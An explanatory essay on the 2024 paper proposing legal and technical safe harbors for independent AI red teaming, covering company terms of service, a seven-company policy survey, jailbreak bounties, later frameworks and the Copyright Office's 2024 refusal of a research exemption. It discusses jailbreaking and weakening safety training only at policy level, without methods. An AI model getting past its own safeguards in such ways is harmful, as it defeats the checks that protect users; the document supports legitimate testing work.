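# "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming": the 2024 paper and its arguments

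## The paper and its claim that company rules deter good-faith testing

The public mostly uses generative AI systems, which produce text, images and other media on request, through accounts. Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service, a contract that the company can enforce by closing the account or going to court. In March 2024, a group of 23 researchers argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) that these contracts were keeping outsiders from testing the systems for flaws. The paper asked AI companies to promise voluntarily not to take legal action against people who test in good faith (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbor).

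Shayne Longpre, a doctoral candidate at MIT, led the group with Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Kevin Klyman of Stanford. Most of their coauthors worked at American universities, and many had published ways in which AI models fail. One coauthor, Reid Southen, is an artist whose dealings with the image company Midjourney are the paper's only detailed case. The paper is dated 5 March 2024. The group posted it to the preprint server arXiv two days later and presented it as a talk that July at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. In the abstract of the conference proceedings version, *Position* (2024), they changed "indemnifying" safety research to "protecting" it. The new word fits better because indemnifying people means covering their losses, and the commitments the group drafted for companies don't promise that.

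An open letter accompanied the paper. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a June 2024 memo aimed at Congress. The letter's second request put more emphasis on who decides on researchers' applications than the paper's short summary does. As quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), it asked companies to use "independent reviewers to moderate researchers' evaluation applications", which would ease the worry that companies pick their own examiners.

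Independent evaluation means testing by people whom the developer neither employs nor selected. Red teaming is testing that deliberately tries to make a system fail or misbehave. In computer security, a red team has permission to act as the attacker, but Longpre and colleagues use the term for outsiders probing released systems, with or without permission. A usage policy lists the uses a company forbids, and breaking it breaks the terms of service. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out what outside testers may test, how they report a flaw, and when they may publish.

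"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" takes its definition of "good faith" from the US Justice Department, which in 2022 defined good-faith security research as testing done solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve safety. The paper extends this definition from security flaws to any unwanted behavior that a usage policy normally disallows. Much of the proposal depends on that extension, because the protections that some companies already offered mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts, and left out problems such as a chatbot writing abuse when prompted in certain ways.

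### The argument

Longpre and colleagues first argue that outsiders find flaws companies miss. Companies have far fewer safety staff than users, and ChatGPT alone had passed 100 million weekly users by the time of the paper. They cite flaws that outside researchers found after release, including safeguards that worked worse in less widely spoken languages and models that leaked private data. Companies invite some outsiders to test models before release, but they choose whom to invite. The paper quotes the line "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework" from a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and a dozen other groups.

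To learn whether a chatbot will write hate speech, a tester has to ask it for hate speech, which the usage policy forbids. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited many of the methods used to produce the published findings.

A company that catches a tester can sue, perhaps under US anti-hacking or copyright law. More likely it closes the account, which its terms allow it to do without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Someone who studies language models for a living needs that account for other work too, so a single risky experiment endangers the rest of their research. In the launch post, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech center at Columbia University, eight of the authors wrote that this risk might dissuade people even when no lawsuit is expected.

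The rules deter researchers largely because researchers don't know what testing the companies will tolerate. Enforcement varies (the paper calls OpenAI's "often lax"), and the companies present themselves as welcoming scrutiny. In July 2023 the leading ones promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. OpenAI wrote in its publication policy that it was important for the broader world to be able to evaluate its products, but when Longpre and colleagues wrote to ask whether its usage policy had an exemption for research, nobody replied. The paper argues that careful people therefore avoid the work, shrink it, or keep the results quiet, which it calls a chilling effect. The rules don't deter people with bad intentions, who would ignore them anyway.

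### The warning from social media

Longpre and colleagues point to social media as a precedent. Social media companies had used their terms of service against people who studied them, suspending accounts and sending cease-and-desist letters. The paper cites a November 2023 Ars Technica report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk, its owner, might sue. The signers of the open letter, quoted in Vision Monday, wrote that AI companies "should avoid repeating the mistakes of social media platforms". The paper also borrows its remedy from the Knight Institute, which had proposed a safe harbor for platform research in 2022.

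AI companies have more control over outside research than Facebook or X ever did. Many posts on a social network are public, so a researcher can read them without the platform's permission, and anyone can use a search engine. In early 2024, the prominent AI systems required an account and their answers did not appear on any public page, so a researcher whose account was closed had nothing to study. Developers also often kept the size, design and training data of their models secret.

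The parallel with Facebook is imperfect because some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without risking an account. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason why so much red teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama 2. But it only partly solves the problem, because most users were on closed products, and a flaw in a downloaded model may not appear in another company's closed product.

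### The evidence

To support its claim that company rules deter good-faith testing, the paper offers a table of six themes, which its authors drew from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who test AI systems. They do not say how many people took part or list the questions.

Half of the table is about deterrence. Researchers delay or cut back safety work because a suspension would cut them off from their other projects, and many wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Those who find something are unsure how much they may publish, so some share it only with close contacts and others don't share it at all. Researchers also tend to choose milder problems, such as testing a mild attack when a more harmful one would teach more, or testing text when images would be more shocking.

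The rest of the table describes poor working conditions more than a chilling effect. Researcher access programs, through which companies grant chosen researchers access, credits or permissions, seem to favor the well connected; the authors report "a strong impression" that knowing people at OpenAI helps. Norms vary widely on whether testers should warn a company before publishing, and companies vary in whether they respond. Testers also have to choose between closed systems, which millions use, and open models, which they can examine properly. The lack of norms can lead testers to rush to publish as well as to stay silent. In an October talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) described academics who want to post a flaw on Twitter before a rival does.

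The evidence that companies punish researchers is firmer, though thin. Longpre and colleagues say they know of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withhold the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity. That is fair to the researchers, but it leaves readers unable to judge whether the work was in good faith or what led to the suspension.

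Southen's case is the exception. In January 2024, Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an article in *IEEE Spectrum* on what they called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem", its tendency to reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, and Southen soon lost hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. In its December 2023 terms, Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

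Southen's case is good evidence that a company will punish unwelcome research, but it is evidence against deterrence, since he kept going and published. It also concerns copyright, where a finding can lead to a lawsuit against the company, and a company might react less strongly to a report that its chatbot is rude. The authors name no AI company that had sued a researcher for testing its model. Their closest example is OpenAI's allegation, made while fighting a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, that the newspaper had hacked its product.

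The authors acknowledge the main weakness, which is that their sample consists of people who chose to do safety research. It leaves out anyone who decided against it, lacked access, or stayed away for fear of liability, and these are the people a chilling effect concerns. Leaving them out may lead the paper to underestimate the effect. But the sample was also made up of the people who wrote the proposal and their colleagues, who had reason to remember their grievances. Because the biases run in both directions and the paper gives no count, the discussions can show that working researchers have this worry, but not how much research it has prevented.

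### Whether the research happens anyway

A skeptic could use the paper's own bibliography to dispute its claim that company rules deter good-faith testing. Longpre and colleagues cite 20 studies of weaknesses in AI models to show how useful outside red teaming is. Nearly all are from 2023, and about half share an author with the safe harbor paper. Some tested open models, where researchers had no account that a company could close. But Longpre and colleagues interpret at least one company's terms as forbidding many of the methods used, and researchers were plainly active in the field.

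Klyman and colleagues took up this objection in their memo. Their answer was that labs with direct connections to the AI companies do much of the research, while thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the legal or personal risk. Longpre said something similar in the October talk: researchers outside the elite labs fear breaking the terms and losing their accounts, and perhaps also spoiling their chances of a job at the companies they test. (Neither safe harbor would do much about that last fear. A company can keep both promises and still not hire its critics.)

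The reply is plausible, but it changes the claim. A good deal of testing now gets done, and the harm lies in who does it and what they look at. That is a smaller loss than if testing stopped, though possibly still a serious one, because people from different backgrounds notice different flaws. It was an artist, for example, who pressed the point about Midjourney's images. Someone could check the new claim by sorting the published studies according to their authors' ties to the companies, but Klyman and colleagues give no such count.

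Outside testing continued in 2026, but not all of it is relevant to the dispute. In May, Bloomberg Government, in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), reported on a study in which the firm Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four leading chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. But asking a chatbot about an election is ordinary use, which nobody would expect the terms to deter. In November the GAO, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published covert tests of whether common AI platforms would help to plan attacks, which is much closer to what usage policies forbid. However, the GAO is the US Congress's audit office, so it has less reason than a graduate student to fear a terms-of-service notice.

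### Suspensions and threats since 2024

Nobody appears to have measured this deterrent effect since the 2024 paper. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), in which six of the paper's authors restated their case for policymakers, says that AI companies often block safety research with restrictive terms or "by suspending researchers who report flaws", but it relies on the 2024 paper for that claim. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), warned in January 2026 that legal ambiguity can slow AI testing. It had an interest in saying so because it was launching its own safe harbor framework.

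In *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026 it reported 11.4 million bans, nearly eight times as many, and 42,000 reversals on appeal. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that the company does not serve, so they don't show how many researchers lost an account. But the increase does make it more likely that a tester who behaves like an attacker will be banned too.

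Pressure has also come from parties that the 2024 proposal did not address. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that in December 2025 Reddit shut a forum of more than 229,000 users devoted to jailbreaking, the practice of getting an AI model past its safeguards, while X was rewriting its rules to make jailbreaking punishable. Many of the forum's users were presumably hobbyists with no plan to report anything, so its closure is weak evidence about research in the paper's sense. A more serious case involves the US government. In June 2026 the Trump administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over the security of its newest models, and Anthropic brought in a well-known security researcher to help assess the concerns. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the administration then cast the researcher as a "radical Democrat", and the dispute raised the question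 of whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. A promise from the developer would not have helped the researcher, who was already working at its invitation.

The clearest recent sign that company terms narrow research is in the ethics statement of *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a November study of how the instructions given to red teamers affect what they find. Under a heading about terms of service, the researchers wrote that they tested only models for which they had "license permission or institutional authorization for adversarial evaluation". Their targets included five models with open weights. They did not say which other systems they would have tested if the terms had allowed it.

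## What seven companies' policies allowed, and what has changed

This part of the argument relies on the companies' public policies rather than researchers' recollections. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, and scored one flagship system from each company on eight criteria.

Three criteria are about access: whether the system has a public API (which lets a researcher's own software send it prompts), whether outsiders can see more of the model than its final answers, and whether the company runs a researcher access program. Two more are whether the company pays bug bounties and whether it offers any legal safe harbor. The others deal with users who break the usage policy: whether the company discloses how it enforces the policy, explains its decisions, and hears appeals.

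| Company and system | Public API | Deeper access | Researcher access | Bug bounty | Safe harbor | Enforcement process | Reasons given | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
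| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, Midjourney v6 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cohere, Command | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |

To get a "yes" on safe harbor, a company had to legally protect research on model flaws beyond security. A weaker commitment to exempt research earned a "partly". To get a "yes" for giving reasons, a company had to tell the user why a specific prompt broke its rules; Google and Inflection gave only general explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic got a "yes" for disclosing their enforcement process because they described it in some detail. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that it used both human reviewers and automated systems. Meta got a "yes" for deeper access because it published Llama 2's weights, and OpenAI got a "partly" because it revealed the scores GPT-4 gives to its five most likely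 next words. Longpre and colleagues give no scoring rule for the API and bug bounty columns, though they say they counted bounties for security research.

Of the 56 marks, 13 are full and 11 partial. No company got a full mark for its safe harbor, for giving reasons for its decisions, or for its appeals process. These three columns matter most to a researcher who has lost an account.

Some of the table's marks may be wrong, because the paper contradicts itself in several places. In the main text, Longpre and colleagues list Anthropic among the companies with bug bounties and Google among those with safe harbors, but the table gives neither company credit for these. In the launch post, they dropped Anthropic from the list of companies with bounties but still credited Google with legal protection for security research. The appendix lists Cohere as having no researcher access program, but the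 table gives it a full mark for one.

The appendix also gives OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney full marks for appeals where the table gives partial ones. Even if the appendix is right, the appeals process may not have helped researchers much. Longpre and colleagues could not find out what criteria the companies applied to appeals, or whether anyone doing public-interest research ever got an account back. They say Midjourney, which gets credit in the table only for its appeals process, suspended the most researchers.

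### Protection for security flaws, little for harmful outputs

None of these discrepancies affects the survey's main finding, that existing protection was mostly limited to traditional security flaws. Meta's policy on Llama 2, for example, covered "integral privacy or security issues", such as extracting the model's training data. Companies left out jailbreaks, hate speech, misinformation and abusive images, although their usage policies listed these as harms.

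The likely reason is that software companies have dealt with outside hackers for decades and have worked out how a tester should report a security flaw and how long to wait before publishing. Generative AI had no such settled norms, as the authors pointed out in Stanford HAI's 2025 brief. The US government made the same distinction as the companies. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, Congress ordered the Defense Department to set up a bug bounty program for AI models, and Klyman and colleagues noted that the program covered only security vulnerabilities.

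The four companies with partial marks for safe harbor had very different policies. Anthropic and Meta each made a narrow legal promise and kept sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith. Cohere made no explicit promise not to sue, but its usage policy allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks", which covers most of what a red teamer does. Testers had to report any forbidden output immediately and use it only to document the attack responsibly. OpenAI's safe harbor, which it had widened shortly before the paper came out, was a fairly broad legal promise.

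The version of the chart in the Stanford HAI brief splits safe harbor into three rows: whether it covers security, whether it covers AI safety and other flaws, and whether the company has given up sole discretion. A researcher choosing a system to test would want to know these things separately, and the authors seem to have come to agree.

Meta's row has as many full marks as OpenAI's, largely because Meta let people download Llama 2. But Longpre and colleagues point out that Llama 2's license ended a user's access if the user brought the model's outputs into intellectual property litigation. Findings like Southen's about Midjourney tend to end up in such cases.

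### Why researcher access programs don't fill the gap

In 2024 few companies let researchers apply for permission to test their models, which weakens the objection that researchers should simply do so. Three companies have full marks for researcher access in the table, but Meta earned its mark by publishing model weights, and the appendix contradicts Cohere's. That leaves OpenAI's program and a limited early access scheme at Anthropic.

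Longpre and colleagues welcomed these programs, especially when they came with free credits, but thought them a poor substitute for a right to test. The programs favor the well connected, and a company that picks the participants can also favor people who share its values. The programs were also underfunded. Unsuccessful applicants often heard nothing, which Longpre and colleagues attributed partly to a backlog and the few resources companies gave the task. A researcher who hears nothing can keep waiting or test without approval and risk losing their account, so the company ends up deciding what testing takes place, even if it doesn't mean to.

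Slow replies are easier to fix than the conflict of interest, since a company could hire more people to read applications. The conflict remains as long as the company chooses who may examine its product, and readers have reason to wonder about the applicants it rejected. Longpre and colleagues raise similar doubts about other corporate displays of openness, such as published reports on internal red teaming, which outsiders mostly can't reproduce. Citing earlier critics of corporate self-regulation, they warn that a patchwork of such measures can give a company "a veneer of open and responsible research" without removing the obstacles researchers face.

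Access programs provide some things that a safe harbor wouldn't. A tester who has only a promise against lawsuits and suspensions still pays for every prompt and sees only what an ordinary customer sees. The two are better seen as complements, and the paper criticizes companies for offering access programs as though they made a safe harbor unnecessary.

### What changed after the survey

In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues judged the resulting policy the closest of the seven to a full legal safe harbor, but did not give it full marks because it remained unclear which activities OpenAI would protect. Read strictly, the word "academic" would also exclude artists and journalists.

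After the paper was published, Anthropic started a bounty for model safety, which the Stanford HAI brief describes as rewarding "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (A universal jailbreak is one that works on many different requests.) This went past the old boundary, since a jailbreak is a flaw in how the model behaves. But the bounty covered only the misuse that worried the company most, so someone who showed that the model gave biased hiring advice could not have claimed a reward. Offering money for certain findings is also different from promising how the company will treat the accounts of people who look for other ones.

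In the February 2025 Stanford HAI brief, the authors concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. They named OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere as partial exceptions and recorded no new protection at Google, Meta, Inflection or Midjourney. Meta still reserved sole discretion over who was acting in good faith. The 2024 launch post had also named Anthropic on this point, but the brief names only Meta. The conclusion rests mostly on the original survey. They added the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, but their chart still listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other systems from the year before.

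*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, a 2026 paper by a different group (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues), compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. The terms had not changed when the group finished in January. The group listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, the longest of the five, then looked for counterparts in the others and sorted the results into 15 categories. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7.

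A shorter list doesn't make a company friendlier to testers, because all five forbid "platform abuse", a category that often included breaching a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit research into how easily users can do this, "red-teaming or not". Google's terms were spread over several documents, and it was hard to tell which applied to Gemini. OpenAI allowed national security uses only with its "review and approval", but Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to ask for it. OpenAI had earlier left an inquiry from the safe harbor paper's authors unanswered, and little seems to have improved since.

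Most of the study is about a different group of researchers, social scientists who use language models as tools. For example, Anthropic's rule against inferring people's emotions hinders research on sentiment in social media posts. The finding on guardrails takes up only a few lines, and Davidson and colleagues interviewed no researchers. They compared terms of service and usage policies, but companies usually put their safe harbors in separate vulnerability disclosure policies. The study is therefore good evidence that the general prohibitions were still in force at the end of 2025, but much weaker evidence about the exceptions. It does not cover Meta.

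Davidson and colleagues propose adding a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms, modeled on existing academic licenses for commercial software and datasets. It would permit genuine research, including research on sensitive topics, under appropriate ethical oversight. This would suit universities, which have ethics boards, better than independent testers, many of whom have no board to approve their work.

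### Promises or mandates

Longpre and colleagues had asked companies for voluntary commitments, and suggested that a public-private body, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, could encourage them. By June 2024, three of these researchers were less hopeful. Klyman and colleagues told Congress that some companies supported the idea but many legal teams were averse to risk. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. Klyman and colleagues didn't name the companies, so readers can't check whether they were the large ones or whether they have since changed their position.

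Their memo asked Congress for two main things. One was to extend the Defense Department's bug bounty program from security vulnerabilities to "unsafe model behaviors". Their draft text would also have had the department write contracts that allowed participation in the program, where appropriate. This relies on the government's power as a customer, so a company with no interest in military sales could ignore it. The other was a safe harbor in law. The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act already contained one for social media research, and Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to extend it to generative AI platforms.

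In the Stanford HAI brief, the authors went further and argued that "policymakers should mandate" safe harbors if companies did not adopt them voluntarily. They pointed to European Union law, which already mandates protections for independent research on social media platforms. But Davidson and colleagues found it unclear whether that law's rules on access to platform data cover language models.

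In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) announced a 34-author paper that offered legal language developers could adopt voluntarily and designs for bounties on AI flaws. The paper also proposed a standard report form and a center to pass reports to other affected developers, since researchers often report a flaw to one developer and overlook others whose models share it. HackerOne's framework, also voluntary, followed in January 2026. It extends to researchers who study safety and other "unexpected" AI behaviors, according to Johnson (2026) in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

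Persuasion can work quickly. OpenAI changed its policy within weeks of seeing a draft, faster than any legislature would have acted. But the companies that act voluntarily are likely to be those that least need compelling. Midjourney, which has the emptiest row in the survey, would gain little by inviting more people like Southen. Companies can also withdraw voluntary commitments. Terms change at irregular intervals, and Davidson and colleagues observe that they typically get stricter.

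Later proposals tend to combine the two approaches. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommended that policymakers and developers both create "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. They would make the protection conditional on following established best practices, and they wanted to avoid a "liability gap". Their support isn't wholly independent of the 2024 paper, since Rishi Bommasani worked on both. Their proposal is also about professional auditors, who would see a company's confidential information under controlled conditions.

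*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) takes the idea further in that direction. Citing the 2024 paper, it suggests that a developer and its evaluator write a legal safe harbor into their contract, so that the evaluator has less reason to narrow the tests or soften the conclusions. The protection would cover only work within the agreed scope, and negotiating it could make the contract slower and more expensive to arrange. This seems sensible for an evaluator who has a contract, but it does not cover the people Longpre and colleagues were trying to protect, who had no agreement with the company.

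State legislatures have since passed AI laws, but they mainly put duties on developers and contain little about testers. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026) reviewed ten bills from seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers, for example, to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. None makes researchers liable for anything, and none contains a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses an advanced AI model.

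This problem is related to the one in the 2024 paper, but Disclose.io, a project that advocates for security researchers, was mainly concerned with people who use a model to test some other system, such as a consultant hired to break into a client's network. A developer with a legal duty to guard against cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse that consultant's requests, and most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the client gave permission. Disclose.io presents this as an inference. It concedes that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills, and that the bills concern disasters, with thresholds such as 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, which no ordinary test approaches. But it argues that companies comply by restricting any capability that might lead to such a disaster. If that is right, the same caution would also affect red teamers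 who ask a model for attack code to see whether it refuses, so laws meant to make AI safer could make it a little harder to test.

Disclose.io found the best wording in Connecticut, where the law defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access, or access beyond what was authorized, that impairs data or a system. A consultant with the client's permission falls outside that definition. A safe harbor would also stop a developer from treating the consultant's requests as misuse, which the definition would not do. The definition also offers little protection to someone who tests a chatbot uninvited, because that person lacks the developer's authorization.

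## The legal safe harbor: a promise not to sue

A legal safe harbor would give testers that authorization in advance. Longpre and colleagues drafted one for companies to adopt, with US law in mind because many of the leading developers are subject to it. Under the draft, a company promises not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. This promise includes four narrower ones.

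One provision of the draft safe harbor deals with copyright. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works and allows civil suits against those who do. A company might argue that its software is such a work and its safeguards are such a lock, so a tester who uses prompts to get past them has broken the law. Under the provision, the company gives up that claim.

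The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law, allows suits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Longpre and colleagues admit that whether this covers attacks on an AI model is legally complicated. Under the proposed safe harbor, the company would make the question moot by declaring the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws.

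Even if neither statute applies, a tester who asks for forbidden outputs has broken a contract. So the company also waives any part of its terms of service and usage policy that would prohibit the research, but only for that research.

The remaining promise covers lawsuits brought by anyone other than the company. If a film studio sued a researcher for getting an image generator to reproduce its characters, the company would "take steps to make known" that the researcher had acted in good faith. That may help in court, but the draft doesn't commit the company to pay the researcher's legal fees or any damages. GitHub, a code-hosting site, offers more protection to participants in its bug bounty. Before it shares the substance of a report with another affected party, it notifies the researcher and gets that party's commitment not to sue. It reveals the researcher's name only with written permission.

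### What researchers owe in return

To qualify for this protection, researchers must test only the systems the company has put in scope and report flaws promptly. They must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing would break the law. They must not disrupt systems, destroy data, violate anyone's privacy or make the service worse for other users. If they find other people's confidential data, they must stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy.

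Longpre and colleagues took these duties from software security, and not all of them fit AI well. Ninety days gives a company time to patch a bug, but a model's biased advice may have no patch and no clear date when it counts as fixed. The privacy rule is a worse fit, because some of the outside research the paper praises measured how much private data a model leaks. Read literally, the rule would require researchers to stop such a study at the first leak.

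The company also writes the disclosure policy. If the policy excludes the company's chatbot or covers only account security, the promise not to sue protects very little. The paper's broad definition of good-faith research therefore matters.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition is that the company must not have "sole discretion" to decide who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both had that discretion in early 2024. A company with that power can withdraw its protection from the researchers whose findings embarrass it most. Researchers know this beforehand, so the promise not to sue does little to reassure those who most need it.

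The paper's alternative comes from the Knight Institute's proposal for social media research. Protection depends on what researchers do rather than who they are, and they must be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary, so the company doesn't make the final decision. But a graduate student who has to prove good faith to a judge has already suffered much of what the safe harbor was supposed to prevent, and the draft doesn't name anyone who could settle a dispute before it reaches court.

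In the guidance for its safe harbors, HackerOne similarly tells organizations not to decide unilaterally whether someone acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree, and if they can't, they should look to best practices and standards. An organization may not withdraw protection retroactively, and protection should not depend on terms that the researcher accepts only when submitting a report. HackerOne wrote this guidance for security research, and it also does not name an arbiter.

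Organizations that adopt HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor of January 2026 make much the same promises as in the 2024 draft. They agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms and support researchers whom a third party sues. HackerOne lists the memo to Congress by Klyman and colleagues among the recommendations it followed. The promises cover only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. A bank that built its chatbot on another company's model could presumably protect people who test the chatbot, but it could not make promises on behalf of the model's developer.

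It is hard to tell which companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. Customers have to opt in, whereas the older safe harbor for security research is on by default for new programs. Companies that opt in get a badge on their HackerOne profile, so a researcher can check them one at a time, but neither the guidance nor the launch announcement names an adopter. The announcement ends with a list of organizations that "trust" HackerOne, including Anthropic, but these are customers for its services in general. When Johnson asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment on the launch, neither responded in time for publication.

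### What a company cannot promise

A company can give up its own civil claims, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing criminal charges. Longpre and colleagues point out that knowingly prompting a model for certain content, especially images and video, is a crime in some places even when the person is red teaming. Many violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act are also crimes, as are willful, for-profit violations of Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

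A company's authorization would probably help a tester accused of hacking, because the offense requires unauthorized access, but it would not help a tester accused of generating illegal images. The company could at least promise not to report testers to the police. GitHub makes that promise for accidental or good-faith violations of its policy, but the 2024 draft does not include it.

Longpre and colleagues write that only a statute could guarantee protection from prosecution, but that a government policy statement could also work. Their model is the Justice Department's 2022 policy for federal prosecutors, which states that "good-faith security research should not be charged". But that policy covers only security research, so someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist answers may not qualify.

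HackerOne pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. In January 2026, its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told Johnson that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". She said that without further guidance from the department, industry had to do the groundwork itself, as security researchers had done before 2022. Even an extended policy would leave the law unchanged, so a later administration could reverse it and companies could still bring civil suits.

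### OpenAI's "hacking" allegation

Longpre and colleagues write that the legal risks "are not theoretical". Companies had used the CFAA against security researchers before. Their best example for generative AI is from February 2024, when OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of hacking in a motion to dismiss the newspaper's copyright suit. The newspaper had prompted ChatGPT to reproduce its articles.

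The newspaper was collecting evidence for its own case, which is quite different from safety research, and OpenAI was not suing it for testing ChatGPT. In April 2025 the judge, Sidney Stein, allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead. The example is weak evidence that researchers will be sued, but it shows that a leading developer was willing to describe unwelcome prompting as hacking once the outputs had become a legal problem for it.

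### The Copyright Office's answer

The US Copyright Office examined the legal threat more fully than any other official body. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions from Section 1201 on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office. One exemption already covered good-faith security research. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another, to let people bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases".

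HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy joined the request and asked for the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too. The last two also wanted it to extend beyond generative AI. Klyman filed a supporting comment with a group of academics, several of whom had co-written the safe harbor paper, and Longpre spoke at the April 2024 hearing. Supporters argued that account requirements, limits on the number of requests and the models' safeguards were all technical locks, and that researchers feared liability under Section 1201 as well as losing their accounts.

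The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office that April, and Senator Mark Warner wrote in May. Both stressed the value of research into the safety and trustworthiness of AI, according to the office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The Register, Shira Perlmutter, had to decide whether Section 1201 was preventing that research, and she never disputed its value.

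ACT, an association of app developers, opposed the exemption, as did the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs and a coalition called Joint Creators II. They said it was far too broad, because manufacturers were putting AI into disc players and televisions, and premature, because lawmakers were still working on AI. They also argued that its supporters had failed to identify any lock that researchers needed to break, and that the obstacle was the terms of use. A lawyer for Joint Creators II told the hearing that the office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

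Perlmutter largely agreed with this last argument. In October 2024 she recommended refusing the exemption, and the final rule followed a week later, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she found that the evidence was all about online AI services, and that their operators could shut researchers out with or without Section 1201.

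She used the safe harbor paper against the petition its authors supported. She cited its remark that researchers favor Meta's downloadable models because testing them cannot get their accounts closed, and quoted its admission that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions".

She then went through the methods that testers had described. A password system is a lock in the sense of Section 1201, and breaking into one could violate the law. But most of the district courts that had considered the question held that a person who logs in with valid credentials has not bypassed the lock, even if the owner forbade the login. So a banned researcher who opens a new account doesn't breach Section 1201. (Perlmutter added that she was not approving of this.)

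In her view, limits on how fast a user may send requests also don't count as locks, because they require the user to slow down rather than supply something like a password. A researcher who waits before trying again is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this.

The safeguards matter most to red teamers, whose job is to get past them. Perlmutter found that they don't control access to a copyrighted work, since an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts passes through them. She also didn't think that a jailbreak prompt bypasses them in the legal sense, because the system processes it like any other prompt and any penalty comes from the company's reading of its terms. She reached a similar view of testers who weaken a model's safety training by training it further.

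### The evidence of fear

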